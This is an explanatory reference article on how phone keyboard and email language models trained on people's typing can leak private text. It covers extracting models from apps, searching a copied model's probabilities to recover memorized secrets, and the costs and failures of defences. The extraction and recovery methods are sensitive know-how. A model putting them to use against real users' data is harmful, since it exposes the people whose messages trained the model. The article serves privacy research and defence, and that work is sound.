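# Privacy risks of language models trained on personal text and distributed to phones

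## Why does copying a model to phones give attackers more to work with?

Phone keyboards and email programs use language models to suggest the next word, and companies train many of these models on text that people have typed. The maker of a keyboard model copies it to the phones that run the app. Anyone who owns one of those phones then has a complete copy of the model and may be able to work out things about the people whose messages were used to train it. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, has been downloaded more than five billion times, according to *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022).

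### From typed words to probabilities

A next-word prediction model uses the words typed so far to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "see you", for example, the model might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.20, "later" 0.15 and "soon" 0.12, and spread the remaining 0.53 over thousands of other words (the figures are invented). A simple keyboard shows only the top three words, as buttons.

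Multiplying the same probabilities gives a score for a whole sentence. If "see" has a probability of 0.01 as a first word, "you" has 0.5 after "see", and "tomorrow" has 0.20 after "see you", then "see you tomorrow" scores 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.20, or one in a thousand. Someone with access to the probabilities can score any sentence this way, including ones the keyboard would never suggest.

The Gboard model that Suliman and Leith extracted from the app has a dictionary of 9,502 words. All words outside the dictionary share a single "unknown" entry. The model turns each typed word into a list of 96 numbers, feeds that list into a network that carries a running state of 670 numbers from one word to the next, and outputs a probability for each dictionary entry. These models are small. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.4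 million parameters (the numbers set during training) for a 10,000-word vocabulary and 6.4 million for 30,000 words. At four bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up less than ten megabytes.

Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters to make the word the person actually typed more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. Raising the probability of "tomorrow" from 0.20 to 0.40 cuts the error from about 1.6 to 0.9. The text needs no labeling because the next word is the right answer. Privacy engineers worry about this process because it raises the probability the model gives to what particular people wrote.

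Companies could train on public text instead, but people don't write messages the way they write encyclopedia articles. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) made this argument for using real typing in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and acknowledged that the potential training data includes everything a person types on a phone keyboard, even passwords. Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes sentences, was also trained on real messages. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) reported in *Gmail Smart Compose* that they had about 8 billion English messages after cleaning and used 80% of them for training. The cleaning replaced infrequent words, personal names and phone numbers with placeholders.

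A keyboard maker regularly retrains its model on more recent text to keep up with news and slang, as Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. According to Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, companies often update a model after collecting a day's or a week's worth of new data, and they send some of the updated models to mobile devices. A phone therefore receives a series of models, each trained on slightly different text.

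### One round of federated learning

Collecting everything people type on a central server would be an obvious privacy risk. To avoid this, McMahan and colleagues, then at Google, proposed federated learning, which keeps the text on phones and sends the model to them. Two years later, Kiddon, Beaufays and Eichner (2018) reported in *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* that a next-word model for a phone keyboard trained this way predicted better than a version trained on a server, partly because the text on phones suited the task better.

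In its original form, training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey with dozens of authors, describe a typical one:

1. The server picks a group of phones (the clients) that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. Each phone downloads the current model and a training program.
3. Each phone trains the model on its own stored text and works out how the parameters should change. This change is the client update.
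4. The server collects the updates and combines them.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

McMahan and colleagues' method combines the phones' contributions in a weighted average, so a phone with 300 training examples counts three times as much as one with 100. According to the survey, training typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 phones in each round. Xu and colleagues chose a minimum of 6,500 phones per round for Gboard and usually trained a model for several thousand rounds before deploying it.

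Phones that help train a model don't use the half-trained versions for live suggestions. When training ends, engineers test the result, try it on some users and then release it to the rest. This last step matters most for privacy. By the survey's rough figures, between a hundred thousand and ten million devices help train a model, while the finished version may go to hundreds of millions. Anyone can get a copy by installing the app, even if their phone played no part in the training.

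Google has since changed how it trains the model. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, already used for Gboard, in which phones upload their training text in encrypted form and the training runs inside isolated hardware on Google's servers. Google still sends the finished keyboard model to the phones.

### The same model on a server and on a phone

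Smart Compose runs its model on Google's machines, and every keystroke sends a new request there. Google therefore keeps several kinds of control that a keyboard maker loses when it ships its model to phones.

The most obvious reason is that the company can no longer limit the number of queries. A server operator can count the requests from each account and slow them down or refuse them, but the owner of a phone can move the model to a computer and run it day and night. Attackers need many queries because they recover text by searching for it. The method that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use starts with thousands of candidate phrases, scores every word in the vocabulary as a possible continuation, keeps the best results and repeats. A server's logs would show such unusual traffic from one email account. Queries to a local copy leave nothing in the company's logs, so the company can't learn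 that an attack took place, whether it succeeded, or who carried it out.

A server can also hold back most of each answer. Smart Compose displays only its top suggestion, and only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. A phone keyboard also shows just a few words, but the app does the filtering, so someone who has the model can bypass the filter and read all 9,502 probabilities. Attackers are often interested in the small ones, because a private phrase may never come near the top three and still have a much higher probability than if nobody had typed it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that restricting access and returning only some of the predictions made their attack less effective without making the model less useful. A company can enforce that restriction on a server but can't rely on it on a phone that belongs to the attacker.

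Copying a model to phones can also give attackers its parameters. Security researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where an attacker sees only the model's answers. In one set of tests that *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews, white-box attacks on models from phone apps succeeded 89% of the time, against 10% for ordinary black-box attacks. Those attacks tried to make models give wrong answers, however, so the figures don't carry over to the recovery of training text. For that, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues needed only a model's full probabilities, not knowledge of its internal design. Much of the extra privacy risk on a phone therefore probably comes from unlimited, unfiltered queries, which white-box access includes.

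Old versions of a model are harder to withdraw once they are on phones. If an operator discovers that a server-hosted model leaks, it can replace the model, and outsiders keep only the answers they have already saved. On phones, some users are slow to update, and others may have copied the old file elsewhere. Companies also commonly test a new model on some devices while others keep the previous one, so two versions circulate at once. An update can overwrite the model inside the app, but it can't remove a copy from someone's laptop. Similarly, if a person asks a company to delete their data, retraining the model without that data doesn't change the copies already distributed.

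Keeping a model on a server doesn't make it safe either. Avent and colleagues note that attackers can often reconstruct a hidden model's parameters from its answers alone. Running the model on a phone also protects the person typing, because it can make suggestions without sending their current sentence anywhere, but it puts the people whose earlier typing trained the model at greater risk.

### Who could attack, and what each one holds

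Avent and colleagues sort possible attackers by their point of access to the system. The table below follows their scheme for the original form of federated learning, with a separate row for attackers who have no copy of the model.

| Attacker | What the attacker holds | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of any phone with the released model | The finished model, plus any earlier releases the owner kept. Full control of the phone gives white-box access; partial control gives black-box access | Any view of the training |
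| Participating client | All of the above, plus the unfinished model in each round the phone joins. A malicious client can also send false updates | Other phones' updates, and the rounds it did not join |
| Operator's server | Every client update and every version of the model | The raw text, and single updates if a cryptographic protocol hides them |
| Operator's engineers and analysts | Whatever the operator lets them see, possibly many versions from several training runs | Usually, single updates |
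| Outsider without a copy | A few suggestions at a time, on someone else's phone or through an online service | Full probabilities and parameters, until the outsider installs the app |

Someone with access to the server is best placed to recover private text. Each client update comes from one phone's text, and Suliman and Leith showed that anyone who sees the update can recover the words typed on that phone and often their order. McMahan and colleagues had warned in a footnote to their original proposal that updates could reveal words. But few people can reach the server, and the company can watch those who do. Phone owners see far less, but there may be hundreds of millions of them.

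Google engineers Zhang, Ramage and colleagues explain in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) that the company applied its strongest anonymization to the models sent back to users' devices, because many more parties can access a model after release, while access controls and code reviews already protected the server. This priority makes sense if Google's staff and systems behave as intended, but a user who distrusts the company has reason to put protecting the server first.

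The newer system that Daly and colleagues describe changes two rows. Phones no longer need to download the unfinished model, so a participating client can no longer see most of the extra information it once could. The operator now stores encrypted text instead of receiving updates, and only programs it has published in advance can process that text. The phone owner's position does not change.

### Theft of the model and exposure of people

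When someone copies a model off a phone, the company may lose something it paid to build, and competitors or criminals may study the copy for weaknesses. This problem is common. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a study that analyzed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Copying can also harm the people in the training data, if the copy reveals what they wrote. The rest of this reference covers the harm to those people.

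Model theft and the exposure of private training text can each happen without the other. A company could publish its keyboard model for free, leaving nothing to steal, and the people whose text trained it would be just as exposed. Stealing a model trained only on public web pages harms the company but exposes no private messages. The two risks also need different remedies. Encrypting the file on the phone makes theft harder, but the private text remains in the model for anyone who gets past the encryption.

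Federated learning doesn't remove that text either, although early descriptions could suggest that it does. McMahan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it could reduce risk by "limiting the attack surface to only the device", whereas ordinary training also exposes the cloud. This is true of stored messages, since there is no central archive to break into. Three years later, McMahan was one of the two coordinators of the Avent survey, which says that giving adversaries direct access to the finished model "widens the attack surface" and that basic federated learning comes with no formal guarantee of privacy.

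If someone types "my sister is back in prison" several times over a few weeks, the sentence never leaves the phone. But the phone's update makes "prison" slightly more probable after "my sister is back in", and the server averages that change into the shared model. With 6,500 phones weighted equally, averaging shrinks the change to a 6,500th of its size. This dilution protects the user, and may be enough for most sentences. But few of the other phones have any text that continues this phrase, so their updates do little to counteract the change, and the same phone may take part again in a later round. The small dictionary also gives some protection, since most phone numbers and unusual surnames are treated as "unknown" and the model can't produce them. It doesn't protect this sentence, because every word in it is ordinary.

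Google's engineers distinguish data minimization, which means collecting and exposing as little as possible along the way, from anonymization, which means that the finished result reveals nothing unique to one person. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists the federated learning of 2017 to 2020 as having data minimization but no formal anonymization. It adds that calling a system federated learning has never been enough to describe its privacy. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) likewise tells organizations to assess each case rather than assume that the resulting models are anonymous. Averaging the phones' updates does not guarantee a limit on how much one person's text can affect the finished model. Guaranteeing a limit requires an additional technique. For Gboard, Google adopted differential privacy, which caps each phone's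 contribution and adds random noise.

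## How easily can someone take a model off a phone?

For a 2022 study, Suliman and Leith of Trinity College Dublin took a working copy of Google's keyboard model out of the Gboard app. It included the model's 9,502-word dictionary and the parameters of its 670 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which carry information forward from earlier words. The model also has a table of about 912,000 entries that converts words into numbers, which it uses both to read each word and to score possible next words. The researchers then trained their copy further on sample text messages to study what leaks during training.

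Researchers have since taken models from many other apps, although strong encryption and unusual file formats can still make the job slow.

### Evidence from 46,753 apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps that ran machine learning on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) stored their models without encryption. Anyone who can download and unpack such an app can copy its model. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of the apps with models encrypted them.

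The other 866 apps encrypted their models, which makes the files unreadable in storage. But an app has to decrypt its model before using it, which leaves a readable copy in the memory of a phone that the attacker may own. Sun and colleagues built a deliberately simple tool to search for that copy. They tried the tool on 82 apps and got 29 of them to run their models. They recovered the model from 18 of those 29, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%.

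Many developers buy their models from the same few suppliers, so one encrypted file can appear in dozens of apps. The 18 recovered models appeared with the same protection in 347 apps. Sun and colleagues report this as 43% of all apps with protected models, but they counted 866 such apps, which makes it 40%.

Extra layers of encryption didn't help much. One loan app encrypted each model separately, bundled the files together and encrypted the bundle again. Another app also encrypted the code that decrypted and ran its model. The researchers recovered both apps' models, because the phone has to remove every layer of encryption before it can make a prediction.

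The success rate is only a rough guide. The team allowed about two hours per app, and 53 of the 82 apps never ran their models, sometimes because they required a local phone number or bank account, so it is unknown whether the protection in those apps would have held. The tool also failed to recover 11 models that did run, and the team chose the Chinese apps partly for their popularity, not at random. Most of the recovered models handled faces or identity cards, not typed text. But a keyboard model also has to be readable in memory, and Gboard's is about the same size as the recovered models, which ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes.

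### Later studies, and Apple's built-in models

Newer tools automate more of the work. DeMistify, reviewed in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, extracts a model and generates the scripts needed to run it outside the app. It succeeded for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Yet Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones, judge that model theft remains "far from trivial". Some developers write their own encryption or use uncommon software to run their models, and an attacker then has to work out how to find, decrypt and reassemble the model. High success rates on popular apps don't show that a careful developer's model would be as easy to take.

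Phone makers also build models into the operating system. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,137 model files and components from Apple's software for phones, tablets, computers and televisions. These small models do jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting when a phone will finish charging. An automated scan found readable parameters in 368 of the 1,137. Much of the collection came from system software that anyone can download, so the researchers didn't have to break into a phone. Where they could compare files in one common format, the iPad and iPhone copies were identical, so anyone who has a copy from one device also has the copy on the others.

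Having the parameters didn't always give the researchers a working model. The US English filter for text messages takes numbers as input, and they never found the component that turns words into those numbers. They had to invent a substitute, so their tests of that filter are only approximate. An attacker looking for private text would face the same problem with any model that came without that component.

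### The larger models on phones and in browsers

Copies of Gemini Nano, a Google language model that can write and summarize text, are already public. Google runs it in the Chrome browser and on recent Android phones, more than 140 million devices according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). One user of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, posted a copy titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* (Chrome Canary is a test version of the browser). Another user, SanFengLee, shared files from the browser in *gemini-nano-from-chrome*.

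The model is easy to copy from Chrome on a desktop computer, where it is stored as an ordinary file of several gigabytes, as Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported. Chrome also downloads new versions automatically, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, so someone could collect successive versions by saving each one. Both uploads came from the browser, so they don't show how hard it would be to take the model from an Android phone. That question is becoming less important because Google is basing the next version, Gemini Nano 4, on Gemma 4, which Google describes as an open model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The two won't be identical, because Google adapts Gemma 4 for phones.

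Members of Apple's developer program could apparently get the phone's built-in language model legitimately, through a toolkit for training adapters, which are small add-ons that specialize the model. The toolkit contained "model assets" that matched a particular version of the system model. These seem to have included the model itself, since a developer's post on the Apple Developer Forums (2025) refers to a file called "base-model.pt". Developers had to accept Apple's terms, which don't prevent copying.

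Apple has since ended support for adapters in version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in the Apple Developer Forums thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. The toolkit therefore can't be used to get the newer on-device models that The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* describes, one of which has 20 billion parameters.

### Defences, their costs and their failures

Encrypting the model file is the easiest defence, and both app developers and phone makers can use it. For example, *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) explains that Apple's format for models in apps allows encrypted delivery. Encryption stops people who only unpack the app, but it can't protect the model while the phone is using it.

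A developer can shorten that exposure by decrypting the model only in memory and erasing it promptly. In 12 of the 15 cases that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the app freed the memory holding the decrypted model without erasing it first. Prompt erasure would have made their attack harder, but it protects a keyboard less, because a keyboard needs its model whenever someone types.

Obfuscation disguises the model's structure and parameters so that a copy is hard to understand. Huang and colleagues compare the overhead of several such schemes. One slows predictions by only about 1% but uses about 20% more memory and adds between 3 and 60 megabytes to the app, an increase that could be several times the size of a keyboard model. Another cuts the share of parameters that an attacker could extract from 99% to 53% but uses 28% more memory. Some developers go further and compile the model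 into program code, so there is no separate model file to find. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a tool that turns such code back into a model. Huang and colleagues point out that obfuscation is inherently limited because the disguised model must still give the right predictions, so a phone running it necessarily carries out the original calculation in some form.

A developer can also tie the model to its app, so that it gives useless answers without a key that only the genuine app can produce. Huang and colleagues review one such scheme. Its checks lengthened startup by 50 to 69%, or about half a second on average, and its automatic version worked for 37 of 43 apps. But the checks run on the attacker's phone, so the attacker can study or alter the app that performs them.

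Secure hardware offers the strongest protection. Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps its memory separate from the phone's ordinary software. A phone's TEE would have to block access by the phone's owner, whereas Google uses similar hardware on its servers to keep out its own staff.

In 2020 Sun and colleagues considered it impractical to run a whole model in the phone's secure part, because phones had limited computing power and the secure part had no easy access to the graphics chip. *TZ-LLM* (2025) presents a way to do this even for a large language model. Huang and colleagues report that users wait 5 to 28% longer for the first word and that later words come 1 to 5% more slowly. A keyboard model of a few megabytes should be easier to fit. But the design doesn't cover physical attacks on the phone's memory, which this hardware leaves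 unencrypted, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. An attacker who owns the phone can attempt both.

Other designs run only part of the model in secure hardware and send the heavy multiplication to the ordinary graphics chip with disguised parameters. The secure part then removes the effect of the disguise from the result. This saves time only if that removal takes little computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that adding a random number to every parameter would hide the model well, but correcting for those numbers would take as much work as the original multiplication. Designers have therefore used simpler disguises, such as shuffling the columns of a parameter table, rescaling them or altering a small fraction of the entries.

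Zhou and colleagues showed that these disguises leave recognizable patterns, and they defeated three schemes that other researchers published in 2025. They propose a stronger disguise but have tested it only against their own attack. Their attack needs the public model that the company used to build its private one, so it may not work on a keyboard model built without one. The attack also aims for a substitute that performs about as well as the original but might not retain the rare phrases that matter for privacy.

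Few apps are likely to have even this much protection, because Huang and colleagues find no widely adopted system that lets ordinary developers run models in a phone's secure hardware. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 companies that their models had leaked, five replied. Two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one was waiting for better hardware.

### Planning for a public model

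Every obstacle to copying a model helps the company that owns it, because some would-be thieves will give up or pay for a license. The people whose messages trained the model need much stronger protection, because once one person posts a copy online, everyone else can use it without repeating the work. That protection would have to withstand every phone owner who tries to break it, including those who try again years later with better tools, for as long as the text stays sensitive.

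Most of these defences also mainly hide the parameters, but an attacker looking for private text may need only the model's probabilities. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker can run an obfuscated model without understanding it. Secure hardware could protect privacy better if, like a server, it released only the top suggestions and kept the probabilities inside. The phone's owner could still send it as many queries as the hardware allowed.

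A designer should therefore assume that every released model is public, because the company can't tell in advance which models will stay secret. This will be too pessimistic for some models, since a few resisted extraction and many will never attract an attacker.

Encrypting the model file doesn't change the model's predictions. But a protection that still works once the model is public has to limit what the model learns about each person during training, which can make its predictions less accurate.

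## What can a single copy reveal about the people whose text trained it?

Someone with a copy of a keyboard model can look for private text by testing which possible phrases have unusually high probabilities. In experiments, researchers have recovered credit card numbers from language models this way. Private text is harder to extract from a model trained on millions of people's typing, because each person supplies a tiny share of the text and the model's dictionary leaves out most unusual names and numbers. Phrases that one person or a small group repeats many times are most at risk.

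### Memorization without overfitting

Every next-word model has to retain something from its training text. It learns that "tomorrow" often follows "see you" because many people wrote it, and this harms nobody. Privacy researchers worry about memorization, by which they mean retaining specific text that the model doesn't need for its task, such as one person's door code.

Memorization differs from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. Overfitting can happen when training goes on too long. At first the model makes fewer errors on both its training text and text that engineers have held back for testing. Later, its errors on the held-back text increase because it is fitting quirks of the training text that don't occur elsewhere. Engineers can watch for that point and stop training.

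Stopping training before a model overfits doesn't prevent memorization, as Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer*. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news, trained a small model to predict the text one character at a time, and stopped when its errors on text held back from training were lowest. Given "My social security number is 078-", the model supplied the remaining digits, even when the researchers took the most likely character at each step. The model had about 600,000 parameters, a quarter as many as the smaller Gboard model, so small models can memorize too.

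In another test, on a twentieth of the same news text, memorization grew as the model improved and peaked at the tenth pass through the data, when errors on held-back text were lowest. The team also tried three standard remedies for overfitting, but could still recover the planted secrets with each one.

Language contains many rare patterns, and a model may have to memorize individual examples of them to predict similar cases accurately, according to theoretical work reviewed in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023). Memorizing a social security number has no such use, but training raises the probability of the number in the same way that it raises the probability of a useful example.

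### Ranking a planted secret

Carlini and colleagues measure memorization with canaries, invented phrases that they insert into the training text. In one experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". After training, they compared the probability the model assigned to that sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers in it. The planted number ranked first, and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

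They convert the rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A secret at rank 1 has the maximum exposure, 29.9 bits, because log₂ of 1 is zero. A secret at rank 1,000 has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0, or 19.9 bits. An attacker working down the ranked list would reach it on the thousandth guess, whereas someone guessing at random would need half a billion tries on average.

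A low exposure is weak evidence of memorization, because a typical number that nobody planted has an exposure of 1. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) recommends comparing results from several canaries with random guessing. Among 1,000 phrases that were never in the training text, for example, the highest exposure would be about 10 by chance.

A secret can have the maximum exposure and still never appear as a suggestion. After "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, but the planted number began with 2, so accepting the top suggestion would have given the wrong first digit. An attacker who can read all the probabilities can track many partial numbers and always extend the most probable one. In a similar experiment, this search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

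The method also works on secrets that nobody planted. Carlini and colleagues used emails that a US regulator had made public from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They trained a separate model on the email of each of several employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. Of the ten secrets they report on, they recovered two credit card numbers and one social security number within hours. Each model was trained on only one person's email, so no other text diluted the secrets.

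Training settings also affect how much a model memorizes. Carlini and colleagues trained two word-level models with different settings to nearly the same accuracy. One memorized a canary so strongly that it could be extracted after being inserted in the training data nine times, while the other memorized much less. A company therefore can't judge from a model's accuracy how much it has memorized.

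### The test on Gmail's Smart Compose

The same paper describes a test on Smart Compose, which Google trained on the email of millions of users. The researchers, some of whom worked at Google, inserted canaries of five or seven random words into the training data between 1 and 10,000 times, then trained the full model on about a billion sequences. They assumed that an attacker already knew the first two and last two words of a canary and had to guess the remaining one or three.

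| Canary's frequency in the training text | Measured exposure | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | Negligible | No |
| 10,000 in a billion (1 in 100,000) | About 10 | No |

An exposure of 10 puts the true phrase among the most probable thousandth of all candidates. How much this helps an attacker depends on how many words are missing. Smart Compose's English vocabulary has 50,000 words, so there are 125 trillion ways to fill a three-word gap, and more than 100 billion of them would rank above the true phrase. If one word were missing, about 50 candidates would remain. An attacker who already knew most of a sentence could therefore narrow down the rest, even though the researchers' search never singled out the right answer.

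This is reassuring evidence about a real product, but it doesn't apply to every keyboard. The researchers attribute the low exposures partly to the vast amount of training text, because the model was trained on each canary fewer times than in their small experiments. A model trained on less text, with many passes through it, could memorize more. The researchers also propose using such results to limit how often unique phrases enter training. Chen and colleagues say that Google tested Smart Compose extensively to make sure that it memorized only common phrases used by multiple people.

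The test also covered only one version of the model. By comparing two versions of a similar model, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered a planted five-word phrase that made up only 1 in 200,000 training sequences.

### What a fixed vocabulary keeps out

Gboard's model treats every word outside its dictionary as "unknown", so when Suliman and Leith tried to recover typed text using it, they couldn't get back unusual nouns or slang. *Now It Sounds Like You* (2023) explains that a model trained this way never learns to represent such words. The model therefore usually retains nothing of a password or rare surname except that some unknown word occurred there.

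Designers limit the vocabulary mainly to save memory, however, so it keeps any sensitive word that is common enough, such as "pregnant" or "divorce".

In *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft measured how often a model's suggestions reproduce text from a single user. They trained a small next-word model with a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 words on a dataset of Reddit posts containing 140 million sentences by 4.4 million people. They then gave the model the beginnings of those posts and accepted only its top suggestion, as someone does by pressing the tab key in an email program. The model correctly continued 3,757 sequences that occurred in only one user's posts. A comparison model trained on news instead of the Reddit posts correctly continued 159, so luck explains only a small part of the total.

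Most of the long sequences came from automated accounts. Of the 759 longer than nine words or punctuation marks, 728 had appeared between 50 and 34,372 times. One was part of a moderation notice that a bot had posted 5,377 times. Few people repeat themselves that often, but many type the same address or email signature again and again. Removing repeated sentences before training would help, and would have caught most of these long sequences.

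Inan and colleagues gave the model the exact words that preceded each sequence, which a stranger often wouldn't know. Researchers distinguish text that a model will complete when prompted with the original from text that an outsider can extract without access to the original. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024), earlier researchers treated the amount a model will complete as an upper limit on the amount an outsider can extract. But someone with a particular target may know a good deal about the wording, for instance that a colleague writes "my new address is".

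The protection disappears when a model uses fragments of words, because fragments can spell any name or number. Inan and colleagues trained an 82-million-parameter model of this kind on text from Reddit. It then reproduced 333,099 sequences that were each unique to one user, up from 115,920 before the training. Many of the sequences that training had made much more probable contained personal details that could identify someone.

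Smart Compose already uses word fragments in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025), which describes Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard, reports that outside analysis of Apple's text predictor found a vocabulary of about 15,000 fragments. SwiftKey's model instead has a vocabulary of 20,000 whole words, and Microsoft replaces names and similar items in its training text with a placeholder. A backup list of 64,000 more words stores only how common each one is, so it can't connect a name with a fact about that person. The developers are considering fragments for future versions of SwiftKey.

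Keyboard makers want larger vocabularies because a keyboard can't suggest a missing word or recognize it when a user swipes it, and may "correct" it when it is spelled properly. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) presents a way for Gboard to discover such words without collecting what people type, and acknowledges that the model used to discover them could memorize private text.

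### Whether federated training helps

In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020), Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Google tested this with a model designed like Gboard's. They divided posts from Stack Overflow, a programming website, among 392,000 simulated users with about 2,000 words each. They planted 90 canaries of five random words. Each canary went to between 4 and 103 users and replaced 1%, 10% or all of their sentences.

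The team then used two tests to count how many canaries each trained model had memorized. In the first, they checked whether the model gave the canary's ending a higher probability than two million random alternatives. In the second, they gave the model the canary's first word and searched for the most likely continuation, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

| Training method | Canaries that beat 2 million alternatives (of 90) | Canaries found by search (of 90) |
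|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, sentences shuffled | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Ordinary training, each user's sentences kept together | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Federated averaging, sentences shuffled among users | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Federated averaging, each user's sentences kept together | 19–26 | 0–2 |

The last row represents federated learning as companies use it, and it shows by far the least memorization. The models were about equally accurate, so poorer learning doesn't explain the difference. The search found a canary only when about 80 of the simulated users had typed it and nothing else.

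Averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement, since it produced the most memorization when the sentences were shuffled. The improvement came from combining averaging with keeping each person's text together. Shuffling scatters a canary across many users, so it appears constantly in training. When it stays with a few people, it enters training only in the rounds they join, and other users' contributions dilute it. The published version of *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning* (2021) suggests that this clustering plays a crucial role. If so, an operator could get the same benefit on its own servers by keeping each person's text together in the same way. Storing the text on phones protects it from other dangers but doesn't itself reduce memorization here.

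Even under federated training, the model ranked between 19 and 26 of the experiment's canaries above two million alternatives, an exposure of roughly 21 bits or more. There were at least a trillion possible endings, so an attacker might still have many candidates to sort through, but the model clearly retained some information about these canaries.

### Ordinary text and larger models

Tests that use canaries made of random words may also miss some copying of real training text. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on data from three clients, then used a plagiarism detector to check its answers for exact copies, paraphrases and borrowed ideas from that data. Federated training produced less copying than central training in summarization (0.43% of prompts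 against 0.56%) but more in dialogue (3.99% against 3.42%) and question answering (2.92% against 2.15%).

Udsa and colleagues think their result differs from Thakkar's because they tested ordinary text instead of random phrases. The number of clients may matter just as much. Their study had three clients, so each contributed a large part of every update, whereas Gboard averages contributions from thousands of phones. The result therefore applies better to a few hospitals training a model together than to a phone keyboard.

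*Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on canaries alone. It examines models that use location data to predict where a person will go next, with networks much like those in language models. In some settings, up to 85% of the journeys in the training data showed strong signs of memorization, and people with regular routines were the most affected. These results didn't correlate with the models' canary exposure.

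Kouam and colleagues consider canaries better suited to language, where a phone number is clearly unnecessary to the model. But private typing also includes routines, such as a daily message about medication, whose general pattern is legitimate for the model to learn. A canary test that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that random strings are safe, but weaker evidence about such routines.

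Larger models trained by a few organizations can leak much more. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one participant in a federated project attack the others. The attacker prompted the shared model with phrases from its own files, and in some versions of the attack also trained its copy further to bring out what the model had memorized. The attacker recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that appeared only in another participant's data. Names, addresses and birthdays were especially vulnerable.

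One way to reduce memorization is to freeze the original model and train only a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports up to ten times less memorization with a negligible loss of accuracy. Some memorization remained, and it grew with repeated text, longer prompts and larger models.

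Outsiders can also extract text from large models without taking part in their training. Satvaty and colleagues cite an early attack on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The attackers confirmed extracting only about 0.00001% of the model's training text, but they had to check each result by hand, so the real amount was probably higher. Later researchers could search the training data of several open models automatically, and found that 0.1% to 1% of the models' output was memorized text.

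These findings are relevant to the multi-billion-parameter models now on phones, but users' private messages are at risk only if companies train those models on such messages.

### Leaks from real products

In July 2016, some SwiftKey users found strangers' email addresses and phone numbers among their keyboard's suggestions. The Next Web reported that one person saw German suggestions and someone else's email address on a phone set to British English. Sophos News (2016) reported that a stranger contacted another person after the stranger's brand-new phone suggested two of that person's email addresses and some phone numbers.

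SwiftKey blamed a fault in its synchronization feature, which copied each user's data between their own devices. It switched the feature off and removed email addresses from its predictions. The Register (2016) called the episode "a potential privacy nightmare", although the company maintained it was not a security issue.

The company's explanation fits the reports. Synchronization could have delivered one person's stored words to another person's phone without any model memorizing them. If a shared model had memorized the addresses, many of its users could have received the same suggestions, and switching off synchronization wouldn't have removed those suggestions.

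There appears to be no publicly documented case of a released keyboard or email model revealing memorized text to a stranger. The recoveries described above all took place in experiments. But such a leak could easily go unnoticed. Neither the company nor the person who wrote the text would have any sign that someone had searched a copied model, and an ordinary user shown a stranger's phrase might take it for an odd suggestion.

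## What do successive versions reveal that a single copy does not?

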